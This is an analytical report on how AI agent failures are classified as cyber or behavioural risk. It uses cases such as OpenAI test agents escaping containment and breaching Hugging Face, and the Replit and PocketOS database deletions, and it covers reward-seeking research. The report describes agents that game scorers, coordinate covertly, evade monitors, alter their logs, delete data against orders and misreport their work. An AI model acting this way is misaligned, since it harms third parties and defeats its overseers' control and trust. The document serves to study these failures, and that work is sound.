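About six of the list's ten entries are mainly about attackers, but the list also covers behavioural failures. An agent that misleads customers could go under "rogue agents" or perhaps "human-agent trust exploitation", although the latter is more about people who approve an agent's actions than about customers.

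OWASP's "rogue agents" entry is too broad. Pursuing the wrong goal, making a false report and carrying out an unauthorised deletion can all go there, whereas hidden instructions, planted memories and fake messages each have their own entry. Curti and colleagues' scheme for bank losses has the same imbalance. A security team that counts its incidents by OWASP entry would learn much more about how attackers get in than about why agents misbehave on their own.

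Security companies can also narrow the OWASP list when they explain it to customers. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes rogue agents as "compromised or malicious agents" that act as insider threats, and its entry on trust covers attackers who exploit that trust. Its definition of rogue agents excludes an agent that faithfully follows a badly chosen target. The security firm Aikido stays closer to the original and includes misaligned agents, such as one that is assigned to cut costs and deletes the backups.

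Narrow wording in one list can spread to others because the people who compile them borrow from each other. According to Sotiropoulos and colleagues, Microsoft's work on agent failure modes refers to an earlier OWASP catalogue of threats.

Another list, MITRE ATLAS, catalogues the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. Its purpose leaves little room for an agent that misbehaves without one. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Risk Taxonomy* shows what can happen when someone tries to find room anyway. The company, which sells AI security products, matched 18 risks from agents to entries in several frameworks, including the OWASP list and ATLAS:

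| Risk | OWASP entry | ATLAS technique |
|---|---|---|
| Goal misalignment, including reward hacking | Agent goal hijack; rogue agents | LLM plugin compromise |
| Gradual drift from instructions | Agent goal hijack; rogue agents | AI supply chain compromise |
| Misleading or manipulating users | Human-agent trust exploitation | LLM jailbreak |
| Reasoning that nobody can trace | None | Exploiting a public-facing application |

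The ATLAS matches are poor. An agent that games its target hasn't suffered a compromised plugin, so looking for one would waste an investigator's time. Enkrypt AI seems to have put these risks under the nearest available heading. Enkrypt AI, not ATLAS, chose the matches, and it did so rather carelessly, listing AI supply chain compromise under two different code numbers. But a company that wants to show its customers full coverage of a well-known framework has a reason to fill every cell.

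Cisco, which makes network equipment and security software, took a different approach and added a category. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* describes the 2026 revision of its taxonomy, which now separates agents that an outsider has redirected from agents that go wrong with no identifiable outside instruction. The new heading, "agentic autonomy failures", has three parts:

- Excessive agency: the agent exceeds its authority, for example by skipping an approval or using a tool that the task doesn't call for.
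- Goal drift: it adds unauthorised work, replaces its goal or gradually abandons its limits during a long session.
- Reward hacking: it aims for the appearance of success, for example by getting round a check on its work.

Cisco separates the two kinds of failure because they need different controls. If a fraudster's invoice redirected the payments agent, the bank should filter what the agent reads. If the agent drifted by itself, a filter won't help, and the bank should look at the agent's instructions and how it measures success.

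The company also wrote detailed rules for borderline cases. Reviewers have to consider everything the agent did in a task, because a single message may look harmless on its own. If an agent deletes a file and then fully restores it, reviewers can remove the label for a harmful outcome, but the breach of authority stays in the records. The records therefore include some near misses that a count of losses would leave out.

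The scheme still has two problems. First, whether an event has "no identifiable external instruction" depends on how thoroughly someone investigated, so a well-hidden attack could be recorded as goal drift. Second, a label may describe only part of an event. Cisco's example of excessive agency is a coding agent that deleted a live database in 2025 and then wrongly reported that the deletion was irreversible. The label covers the deletion but not the false report, which could have stopped the owner from trying to recover the data.

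Even so, the revision is evidence that security lists can describe behavioural failures. Cisco published it nine months after the first version. Banks took years to move far beyond the Basel table, though a voluntary list is much easier to revise.

### The Binance theft

The theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 fits the security view. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) describes the sequence of events, based on the company's own report.

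The Binance hack began in June, when an engineer tried to install a popular AI coding tool and downloaded malware with it. Binance's security staff noticed and replaced the computer, but the hackers had already learned who else worked on the systems that hold the exchange's currency. In September they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes several rounds of interviews for a company that did not exist, including a video call with its supposed chief executive. The engineer then downloaded a coding test that contained more malware, which Binance's protection software missed.

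On 20 October the hackers used this engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a script on the service that authorises transfers. The first transfers, worth almost $400 million, triggered an alert, but another $1.4 billion in bitcoin left after staff began investigating. Binance and other platforms later froze about $2.85 billion. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

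All three definitions cover this theft, and the security chief is the natural owner of the risk. A new category for misaligned agents wouldn't have helped, because nothing in these accounts suggests that the AI tool pursued its own goal. Greig and Constantin don't explain what the tool did, so it may not have been an agent.

Ori Segal, who runs a company that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, thinks the AI tool was the only new element in the Binance hack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he lists the other elements as a poisoned installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission. None of these needed AI, and security teams have dealt with all of them for years.

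Having the right category didn't prevent the loss, just as it hadn't at Société Générale. Binance knew the danger well, since it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean attempts that year. But when the money began to leave, its staff had to work out a procedure for cutting off access, which delayed their response.

Segal also notes that a company might hear of such an attack too late, because an employee who suspects that a job interview was fake has to admit to looking for another job in order to report it. Segal has no evidence that this happened at Binance, but recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish people who come forward. If employees are too afraid to report an attack, the company can't record it under any category.

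Binance's fixes included tighter device controls and more AI-based detection of unusual behaviour. This detection could also help against an agent that suddenly starts to misbehave without an attacker.

Two months before the theft, Binance launched a service that lets AI agents trade on customers' accounts. According to *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary in the OECD's AI incident monitor, the service has no built-in limit on losses, so customers have to set their own limits on separate subaccounts. An agent could lose a customer's savings through bad trades while using its access as intended, without any failure in Binance's security. A register built around cyber risk would clearly cover the theft, but probably not those trades.

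### What cyber insurance leaves out

Insurers pay only if an event fits the policy's definitions, so the wording can determine whether a loss is covered. In *Artificial Insurance*, Kenneally (2025) examined how seven common types of business insurance cover 15 AI risks. Cyber policies offered the strongest cover overall, especially for data breaches, system failures and flaws that attackers can exploit. But they had significant gaps for discriminatory outputs, operational failures unconnected to security, and what Kenneally calls autonomous AI actions, meaning steps an AI system takes without human oversight.

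Insurance rarely covers autonomous actions unless someone can link them to a security failure. Kenneally's example is the coding agent that deleted a database in 2025, which Cisco classified as excessive agency. Yet Kenneally gives cyber policies a strong rating for "AI system failures", which include unexpected behaviour that leads to incorrect actions. A deletion could count as either an autonomous action or a system failure, and the policyholder and insurer would have reason to dispute the classification because it could decide who pays.

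The bank would have a fairly good claim under a cyber policy for the hijacked payments agent, but a poor one for the agent that misled customers. A policy for professional errors in technology services might help in the second case, if the bank had bought one. A bank that assumes its cyber policy covers everything its agents do may therefore take fewer precautions than it needs. Kenneally warns of this false confidence, and also warns that insurers' older policies may cover AI losses that the insurers never priced in.

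Kenneally also examined 11 controls that cyber insurers commonly ask for, such as backups, activity logs and limits on privileged accounts. Each control received a score from 0 to 3 against each of the 15 risks. The formula for one risk is

effectiveness = total score / (11 × 3) × 100%

and the rest, up to 100 per cent, is the gap. The average gap came to about 78 per cent.

The 78 per cent figure reflects how many of the controls address each risk and how strongly, not the share of losses that would get past them. Suppose backups fully protect a bank against an accidental deletion and score 3, while the other ten controls are irrelevant and score 0. The total is 3 out of a possible 33, which gives an effectiveness of 9 per cent and a gap of 91 per cent, even though the bank can restore everything. A risk that many controls address a little can therefore score better than one that a single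 control solves. The ranking of the risks is probably more informative than the average. Discrimination, autonomous actions and harmful outputs had both weak controls and poor cover, while security flaws and the theft of computing power did well on both.

The ratings are also one expert's reading of policy documents, as Kenneally acknowledges. Insurers had published hardly any data on claims involving AI, and nobody systematically checked whether a second reader would give the same scores. Insurers could pay more or less than the policies suggest.

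Some insurers, such as Munich Re and Armilla AI, have begun to fill the gaps by guaranteeing AI systems' performance. Kenneally hopes that insurers will also demand better controls, as they did when they pushed companies to adopt multi-factor authentication. They could require human approval for important decisions, or ask how often a system hacks its rewards. However, one proposed change to cyber policies would widen the definition of a security failure only to include attacks specific to AI. This would help the victim of a hijacked agent, but the owner of an agent that misbehaved without an attacker would need a separate addition to the policy.

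### The case for the cyber view

The best argument for keeping agents under cyber risk is that security departments already have much of what a bank would need to deal with a misbehaving agent. DORA requires a European bank's board to review the budget for digital resilience and take ultimate responsibility for ICT risk. Staff must limit access to what each task requires, test and approve software changes, and watch for unusual activity. They must also keep backups, and records of what happened before and during a disruption.

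Most of these measures work whatever the cause. If an agent deletes a supplier's record by mistake, a backup restores it just as it would after an attack. DORA requires firms to protect data from human error and poor administration, and the FSB's concept of an insider threat covers any trusted entity. The law also requires most firms to reassess the risk after each major change to their systems, which partly addresses Rozen's complaint that registers go out of date within weeks. A department for AI behaviour would have to rebuild all this or borrow it from the security team.

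A good security investigator expects concealment and looks for a record that the suspect couldn't have altered, a habit that the people who questioned Jérôme Kerviel often lacked. An agent's claim that all the accounts agree should be treated the same way, and Kroll recommends giving agents no automatic trust. A security team may therefore be better prepared for deceptive behaviour than the accounts department.

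Yee-Sobraques is less concerned with categories and expects faster reactions to do more good than better taxonomies. The article proposes that firms measure the average time they take to contain a problem. Reducing that time would have been sensible at Binance. Kroll finds that attackers can begin to spread through a network within 29 minutes, while many security chiefs are comfortable with 24 hours to respond.

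A security team can contain an incident only after noticing it. Security tools are good at detecting when an account does something without permission or is far more active than usual. An agent that misleads customers about refunds sends ordinary messages from its own account, perhaps at the same rate every day. The logs would contain every false statement, but only a reader who knows the refund rules would recognise them as false, and security analysts usually don't know those rules.

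The review after an incident can also miss a behavioural cause. DORA requires a firm to analyse the causes of any major incident that disrupts its core activities and to identify improvements to its ICT operations. The review must cover, among other things, how quickly staff responded to alerts, how well they carried out the forensic analysis and whether they informed the right people. These questions suit a break-in, but for the refund agent the bank would also have to ask why it judged the agent by the number of requests closed. The person who set that target probably works in customer service.

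## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to do so. OpenAI staff had noticed parts of this behaviour since late May. OpenAI first called it a cyber incident and later called it misalignment, meaning that its models had not done what people intended. This change raises the question of whether the first label obscured the behavioural failure.

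Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report. Three outside researchers also spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers what the agents did between 26 June and 13 July. It doesn't assess OpenAI's safeguards or the company's own investigation, so almost everything we know about the staff's decisions comes from OpenAI.

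### Two months of signals

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to find the limit of what the models could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access.

Agents had begun leaving messages for one another in May, during training. One agent needed a missing file and left a note asking others to share it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the notes grew into an improvised message board.

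| Date | What people noticed | Who noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and unauthorised internet access | An internal team at OpenAI | Did not shut anything down |
| 27 June | Suspicious network activity, which they traced to the ExploitGym test and the message board | On-call staff responding to a security alert | Advised that the test need not stop |
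| 5 July | An outage, and signs that someone had taken control of an internal service | Security responders | Opened a security incident and repaired the access controls; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11 to 13 July | The intrusion | Hugging Face's security team, but nobody at OpenAI | Hugging Face stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July |
| 19 July | Unusual account activity inside OpenAI | Staff responding to a security alert | Began to stop the tests the same day |
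| 20 July | Evidence that linked the agents to Hugging Face | OpenAI's responders | Told Hugging Face, then the public on 21 July |

OpenAI does not say which team noticed the agents in May or whom that team told. The staff who responded on 27 June had connected the alert with both the test and the message board. Yet eight days later, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not know that the board existed or why the messages mattered.

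The July repair happened to erase the board, and OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). By 8 July the agents had a new board and were back on the internet. The outside researchers counted about 1,200 agents that used the board, 700 of which took part in the intrusion.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI by the time OpenAI realised that its models were responsible.

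### From cyber incident to misalignment

According to Willison (2026), Hugging Face at first described an attack by an AI agent running on an unknown model. That was accurate from Hugging Face's side, because an outsider had broken in. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford, quoted by Common Dreams, said "The AI itself was the attacker". At OpenAI it was a behavioural failure, because no attacker had directed the agents. But the FSB, NIST and DORA definitions of an incident would almost certainly cover the events at both companies, so both had a category for them.

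On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident" and filed the announcement under "Security" on its website. The announcement was mostly about software vulnerabilities and lessons for defenders. But OpenAI also described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test and mentioned a need for better alignment, so it had not entirely overlooked their behaviour. Three days later, a spokesperson called the incident "an important moment for AI safety", according to Fortune (2026).

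The emphasis had changed by 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. It calls the incident a "warning shot" because agents had got round technical controls and taken dangerous actions that no human directed. In September the company explained the change in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. It had first understood the incident mainly as a security issue because the agents had compromised a whole platform, but later concluded that the agents had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

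The OECD incident monitor's entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), which has an AI-generated summary, treats the incident as an AI malfunction that led to a cyberattack. This is arguably the neatest classification because it separates the cause from the event, which the Basel table often does not do.

OpenAI's remedies changed along with its description of the incident. In July it mostly listed tighter infrastructure controls, repairs and joint forensic work, and in August it added detailed plans for training, monitoring and incident response. The new description may have contributed to this change, but OpenAI also knew more after five weeks of investigation.

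### Four patterns of behaviour

OpenAI identified four patterns in the agents' actions and written reasoning: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another.

The reward hacking had begun in training. One agent had to recreate a piece of software, but obtained the original and copied it. It received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Within hours of finding one another during the July test, the agents could produce answers without solving the tasks, according to outside researchers cited in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The agents entered Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make it accept the answers as legitimate. But OpenAI's own scorer didn't check how an agent had reached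 its answer, so the intrusion didn't improve their scores.

The persistence had a lot to do with the test. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

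This doesn't prove that impossible tasks cause misbehaviour, because agents may work longer on hard tasks, and OpenAI found that agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the board. Still, the agents rarely gave up, and OpenAI now wants to train them to recognise a broken task and stop. The invented bank's payments agent could face a similar problem if the bank told it to match every invoice by the end of the month and one supplier had sent the wrong invoice.

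OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication came from training in which it taught agents to work together through an approved tool. Agents that should have worked alone then found other ways to work together. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed fairly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

The agents also adopted goals from one another. One wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. Some agents refused to take part. Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). At Wells Fargo, by contrast, many employees had complained to the ethics line.

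Some agents also tried to alter the records of their own actions. OpenAI found little evidence that they did so to mislead human reviewers rather than the automatic scorer, so this is a borderline case of deceptive behaviour.

### Did the security label narrow the response?

The events of early July support the idea that treating the incident as a cybersecurity problem overlooked the agents' behaviour. OpenAI recorded the event, and its staff took the affected service offline, revoked the agents' access, blocked the known weaknesses and told the software's maker about the flaw. These steps were sensible but fixed only part of the cause, because the agents still had the same unsolved tasks and the same tendency to look for a way round them.

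A purely technical repair also did not address how the delay had affected the models. The agents that created the second message board had been learning during the weeks the first one existed, and OpenAI thinks training reinforced the use of such channels. Each week without action may therefore have made the agents harder to contain, even if the network's flaws stayed the same.

But the security label can't easily explain the inaction in late May, because there is no sign that anyone had opened a security incident by then. A stricter security response might even have worked better in July. If a human intruder had taken control of an internal service, OpenAI would have been very unlikely to let the same person back onto its network two days later. It did roughly that with the agents, perhaps because staff saw them as part of a test rather than as intruders.

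Suspicious activity on 27 June may also have looked normal, because agents taking the ExploitGym test are supposed to exploit software. We don't know whether the on-call staff reasoned this way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning.

### Did the information fail to reach the right people?

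This explanation has better evidence. In May, one team had seen the agents use the message board and reach the internet, and the on-call staff had traced the June alert to the board, but the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about it. Forlini also reports that the monitoring systems failed to alert the researchers running the test. As with the alerts at Société Générale, several people each had some of the information, and nobody combined it in time.

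Better communication might not have been enough, though. The people who responded on 27 June knew about the message board and still advised that the test could continue. Their superiors might have agreed. A report of the May observations would have helped only if someone had recognised that agents sharing information across separate tests could do much more than one agent alone.

### Was there no rule for stopping a test?

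OpenAI seems to have had a suitable risk category and procedure on paper. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists loss of control separately from cyber offence and includes a procedure for detecting, investigating and reporting critical safety incidents. Staff could also stop a test, and on 19 July they began doing so about five and a half hours after the alert.

They apparently lacked a clear rule for when to use that power. OpenAI has since introduced one for the most severe alerts, under which responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. After the alert of 27 June, the on-call staff could let the test run because they saw no need to stop it. The alert was genuine, so the new rule would have required them to pause the test if OpenAI had rated the alert that severe.

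Pausing tests after a problem helps only if people use the pause to find the cause. OpenAI had already paused its tests in early July, then restarted them after repairing the access controls.

The missing rule therefore seems to best explain what happened on 27 June, and poor communication seems to best explain the decision to resume on 7 July. The security label probably made the July repair look more complete than it was. OpenAI has published too little about late May for us to choose between the explanations.

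### What security monitoring caught

Security monitoring made the final detection on 19 July, when OpenAI's cybersecurity tool flagged unusual account activity. Within a day, the investigation had led staff to Hugging Face. The same tool had also raised the June alert. At Hugging Face, the security team and its own AI agents detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing why the intruder wanted the data. A register built around cyber risk would have included the controls that made all of this possible.

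But OpenAI detected the incident late and partly by luck. The intrusion had ended six days earlier, and a separate attempt by agents to gain control of OpenAI's own systems set off the alert. If the agents had stopped after leaving Hugging Face, OpenAI might have learned of its role only when Hugging Face traced the intrusion back to it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* points out that the monitoring tool was itself at risk, because the agents had read some of its credentials.

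OpenAI also had monitors that checked a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it had not run them on these tests. It says the current version of the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, which is plausible because the agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing. However, OpenAI has since improved the monitors with the benefit of hindsight, and staff did not stop the test when they received a genuine alert two weeks before the intrusion.

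This kind of monitoring may also become less useful. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI's evaluations of Astra, a newer model, showed a substantial decline in how much its reasoning reveals about possible misbehaviour.

### The dispute over "rogue"

Many headlines said the agents had gone "rogue". The cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward rejects the word in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. He thinks the agent did what people had asked, but cheated to do it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks the word fits if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, without implying malicious goals. He adds that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task.

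Hobbhahn has the better case on this point. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then continued because the task seemed impossible and other agents were doing it. Woodward is right that this didn't require rebellion or malice, but an instruction to solve a task doesn't include permission to break into another company.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), a group of former officials and researchers, have a different objection, which applies to both "rogue" and "misaligned". In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, they argue that these words draw attention away from decisions by OpenAI's managers. They count 64 days from the first warning in May to 29 July, when OpenAI shut down the last copy of the model involved. In that time, OpenAI loosened its rules for some tests and resumed those tests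 after a serious compromise. It later fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. Nguyen and colleagues prefer to describe the incident as conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards, for which a company can be held to account.

Their warning is fair. Managers at Wells Fargo blamed dishonest employees and left the sales targets unchanged, and a company could similarly blame a misaligned model. OpenAI, however, did admit weaknesses in its safeguards and in how it handled early warnings. Nguyen and colleagues also worry that an inquiry that starts with the model's behaviour will help the company defend itself. But studying that behaviour produced the finding about unsolved tasks, which points to a human decision to give agents tasks they might never solve, a great deal of time and no safe way to give up.

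### A similar case with a different label

OpenAI's agents had also taken over DseWiki, a largely dormant German website about programming. According to Nolan, they used it for about two months to exchange tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors, and made more than 15,000 edits. The activity stopped abruptly after visits from OpenAI's web addresses, so OpenAI staff had probably noticed and intervened.

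OpenAI treated this episode as misalignment from the start and confirmed it only after Reuters had reported it. The company said the episode resembled misalignment it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for reporting such cases. The Hugging Face incident, in contrast, went through a conventional security response, and OpenAI disclosed it the day after discovering its own involvement, as SiliconANGLE notes.

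The label may therefore have affected who heard about each case, with the cyber label leading to more openness. But the cases also differed in other ways. Hugging Face had already announced a serious break-in, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet. The wiki was a small site and the harm was less obvious. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to stay silent, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so.

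The law also covered break-ins more clearly than strange behaviour. Nolan found no American law that required OpenAI to report the wiki episode. The EU code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the episode fits neither category cleanly, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI did report the episode to the European Commission, which wouldn't say when it received the report.

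### What OpenAI changed

In its technical report, OpenAI concludes that agents' behaviour can take forms that "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". It is adding a procedure for misalignment to its existing plan for AI safety incidents. The procedure should settle:

- which behaviours and security signals staff must escalate, and how urgently;
- which safety, security and other teams must take part in the response;
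- who can pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart.

These changes cover ownership and decisions as well as categories. The listed triggers include unauthorised coordination between agents, which would apply to the message board even if the agents had not broken into anything. The company is also connecting its monitors of models' reasoning to alerts for both security staff and researchers. It hopes eventually to stop dangerous activity automatically if nobody responds.

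OpenAI is tightening its security by isolating risky tests more thoroughly and restricting their routes to the internet. These measures should help contain an agent whatever it is trying to do. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI is therefore also changing its training to reward agents for stopping safely and to make them distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

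In September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. The framework gives such cases a way to become public even when there has been no break-in. But it is voluntary, so OpenAI still largely decides which cases outsiders hear about.

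## AI agents that did harm with no attacker present

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a hacking test with some safeguards switched off. Most organisations use agents for routine work, such as writing software, paying bills or answering customers. When one of these agents causes harm, investigators may have a security log, which shows which account ran which command, when, and whether the system allowed it, and a transcript, which contains what the agent read and wrote, including its instructions. A security team will probably start with the log, which reveals a lot about a deleted database but much less about a false statement.

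### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a network for people who run software companies, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had announced a code freeze, during which nothing was supposed to change, but the agent deleted the app's live database. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, the agent had repeatedly been told not to make changes. SFist (2025) reports that it was also supposed to show every proposed change before making it.

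*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the agent then admitted it had deleted the database "without permission". But it had also reportedly produced false test results and invented data, and it told Lemkin that he couldn't recover the database by rolling the app back to an earlier version. The rollback worked, as Lemkin wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces. The Stack notes that Replit's quick-start guide said a rollback would also undo changes to the database.

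According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. If it didn't know, its answer was an ordinary error rather than deception. The false test results look worse because they presumably made the agent's work seem better than it was.

A security log would have shown a permitted account running a permitted command, which would have helped Lemkin work out what he had lost and when. But he had ordered the freeze in words, and the agent's permissions evidently did not enforce it, so an analyst would have had to read the transcript to learn that the agent had disobeyed him.

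Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered a refund. The company began separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and developed a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. These measures should prevent or undo a similar deletion, but they would not stop an agent from inventing test results.

### The PocketOS deletion

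A similar case from 2026 is better documented because the company that hosted the database published its own account. A coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry dates the deletion to 24 April. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 inside the code editor Cursor. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, reports that the deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage.

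The agent was doing a routine task in a test copy of the system. It searched for a token, a kind of password that lets one program send commands to another, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, quoted in The Daily WTF, said the company had created the token only to add and remove web addresses and did not know it could also delete stored data.

Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the view of Railway, the hosting company. The token the agent used gave access to everything in the account, the broadest of four levels. Railway offered narrower ones, but its website didn't make it obvious which to choose. Because the agent's request carried a valid token, Railway's software treated it like any other automated job and deleted the data at once. If a person had clicked "delete" on the website, PocketOS would have had 48 hours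 to undo the deletion.

The backups seemed to be lost too. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that they were on the same storage volume as the live data. But Railway recovered the database and now delays all deletions by 48 hours, as Tom's Hardware also reports. The OECD entry dates from before the recovery was widely known and still describes significant data loss.

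This is a borderline case of an unsafe agent action, because the agent used a token that nobody had given it for the task. The security log would have been more useful here than in the Replit case, because a monitoring tool could have flagged that a token for managing web addresses was deleting storage. Nobody could have responded within nine seconds, though. Crane blamed the permissions and the backups more than the model. On that view, a cyber register would have led the company to roughly the right repairs.

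### How common such failures are

Several groups now collect cases like these. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, assembled 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. They record separately whether an attacker was involved and whether anyone suffered real harm:

| Kind of record | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
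| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw that researchers or vendors disclosed | 199 | 2 |
| Demonstration by researchers | 86 | 3 |

Failures without an attacker make up 19 per cent of all records but 47 per cent of the records of real harm. Counting every record therefore makes these failures look much less important than they are, because security researchers publish many flaws that nobody has yet exploited.

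The registry also includes some robots and other physical systems. It has 81 harmful records in which a generative AI system took the harmful step itself. Of these, 34 involved no attacker, 44 were attacks in real use, and the other three came from disclosures and demonstrations.

Kumar and colleagues stress that these figures can't show how often agents fail. Nobody knows how many agents were running without incident, and companies seldom report that a control worked. A single research website supplied the largest block of records. The searches were in English, and the researchers' employer sells security products for agents. Companies may also disclose some kinds of failure more than others. A deleted database causes an outage that customers notice, whereas a company can correct a false statement without telling anyone, so the registry probably misses many of the less visible failures.

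Testing also tends to overlook harm that agents cause without an attacker. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for agents, and found that every test involves an attacker's hidden instruction. A bank could run all of them on its payments agent without learning whether the agent might delete something when no attacker is involved.

Other collections are harder to compare. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases of damage with no attacker, but it comes from Cyera, a security company with products to sell. Wang and colleagues studied 695 incidents from two public databases, which include chatbots as well as agents, and sorted them by how the interaction between people and the system failed. They checked a sample of 280 records that their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests they missed about 230 in all.

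The number of near misses may be far larger. In September 2026, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Scoop*, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had done something problematic, such as bypassing a safeguard or trying to evade a monitor. Most were not known to have caused real harm, and some came from tests in which the companies tried to provoke misbehaviour. The headline calls the episodes "security incidents", although they concern the models' own behaviour.

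### Goal misgeneralisation, from a video game to language models

The standard example of goal misgeneralisation comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*) trained an AI system to play it. The system earned its reward by getting the coin, which was always at the far right-hand end of the level during training.

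The researchers then put the coin in random places. The system still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which had earned as much reward in training as going for the coin. When the researchers moved the coin in only about 2 per cent of the training levels, the problem became much less common.

A log of the character's moves would have shown competent play and no errors, so recognising the failure required knowing that the coin was the goal. The invented bank would have the same difficulty if its payments agent had learned to pay the largest invoices first. Every payment in the log would be correct and authorised, and someone would have to compare payment dates with due dates to notice that small suppliers were being paid late.

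Training language models involves a similar ambiguity. Developers often use an automatic grader to score a model's answers. As long as the grader rewards what people want, a model that tries to do what people want will behave the same way as one that tries to get a high score.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model acts on what it believes a grader rewards or on what it believes its developer wants. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on opposite sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders at OpenAI who prefer honesty. The other described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who prefer finishing the task. Both copies then got a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

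The researchers did this with versions of OpenAI's model o3 from two stages of one training run. The figures show how often each copy broke its promise, in about 300 attempts:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on the grader's supposed preference. Its rate of 87 per cent was close to the rate before it was given any of the documents. In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues studied a version of another model, gpt-oss-120b, that had been trained to hack its rewards. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

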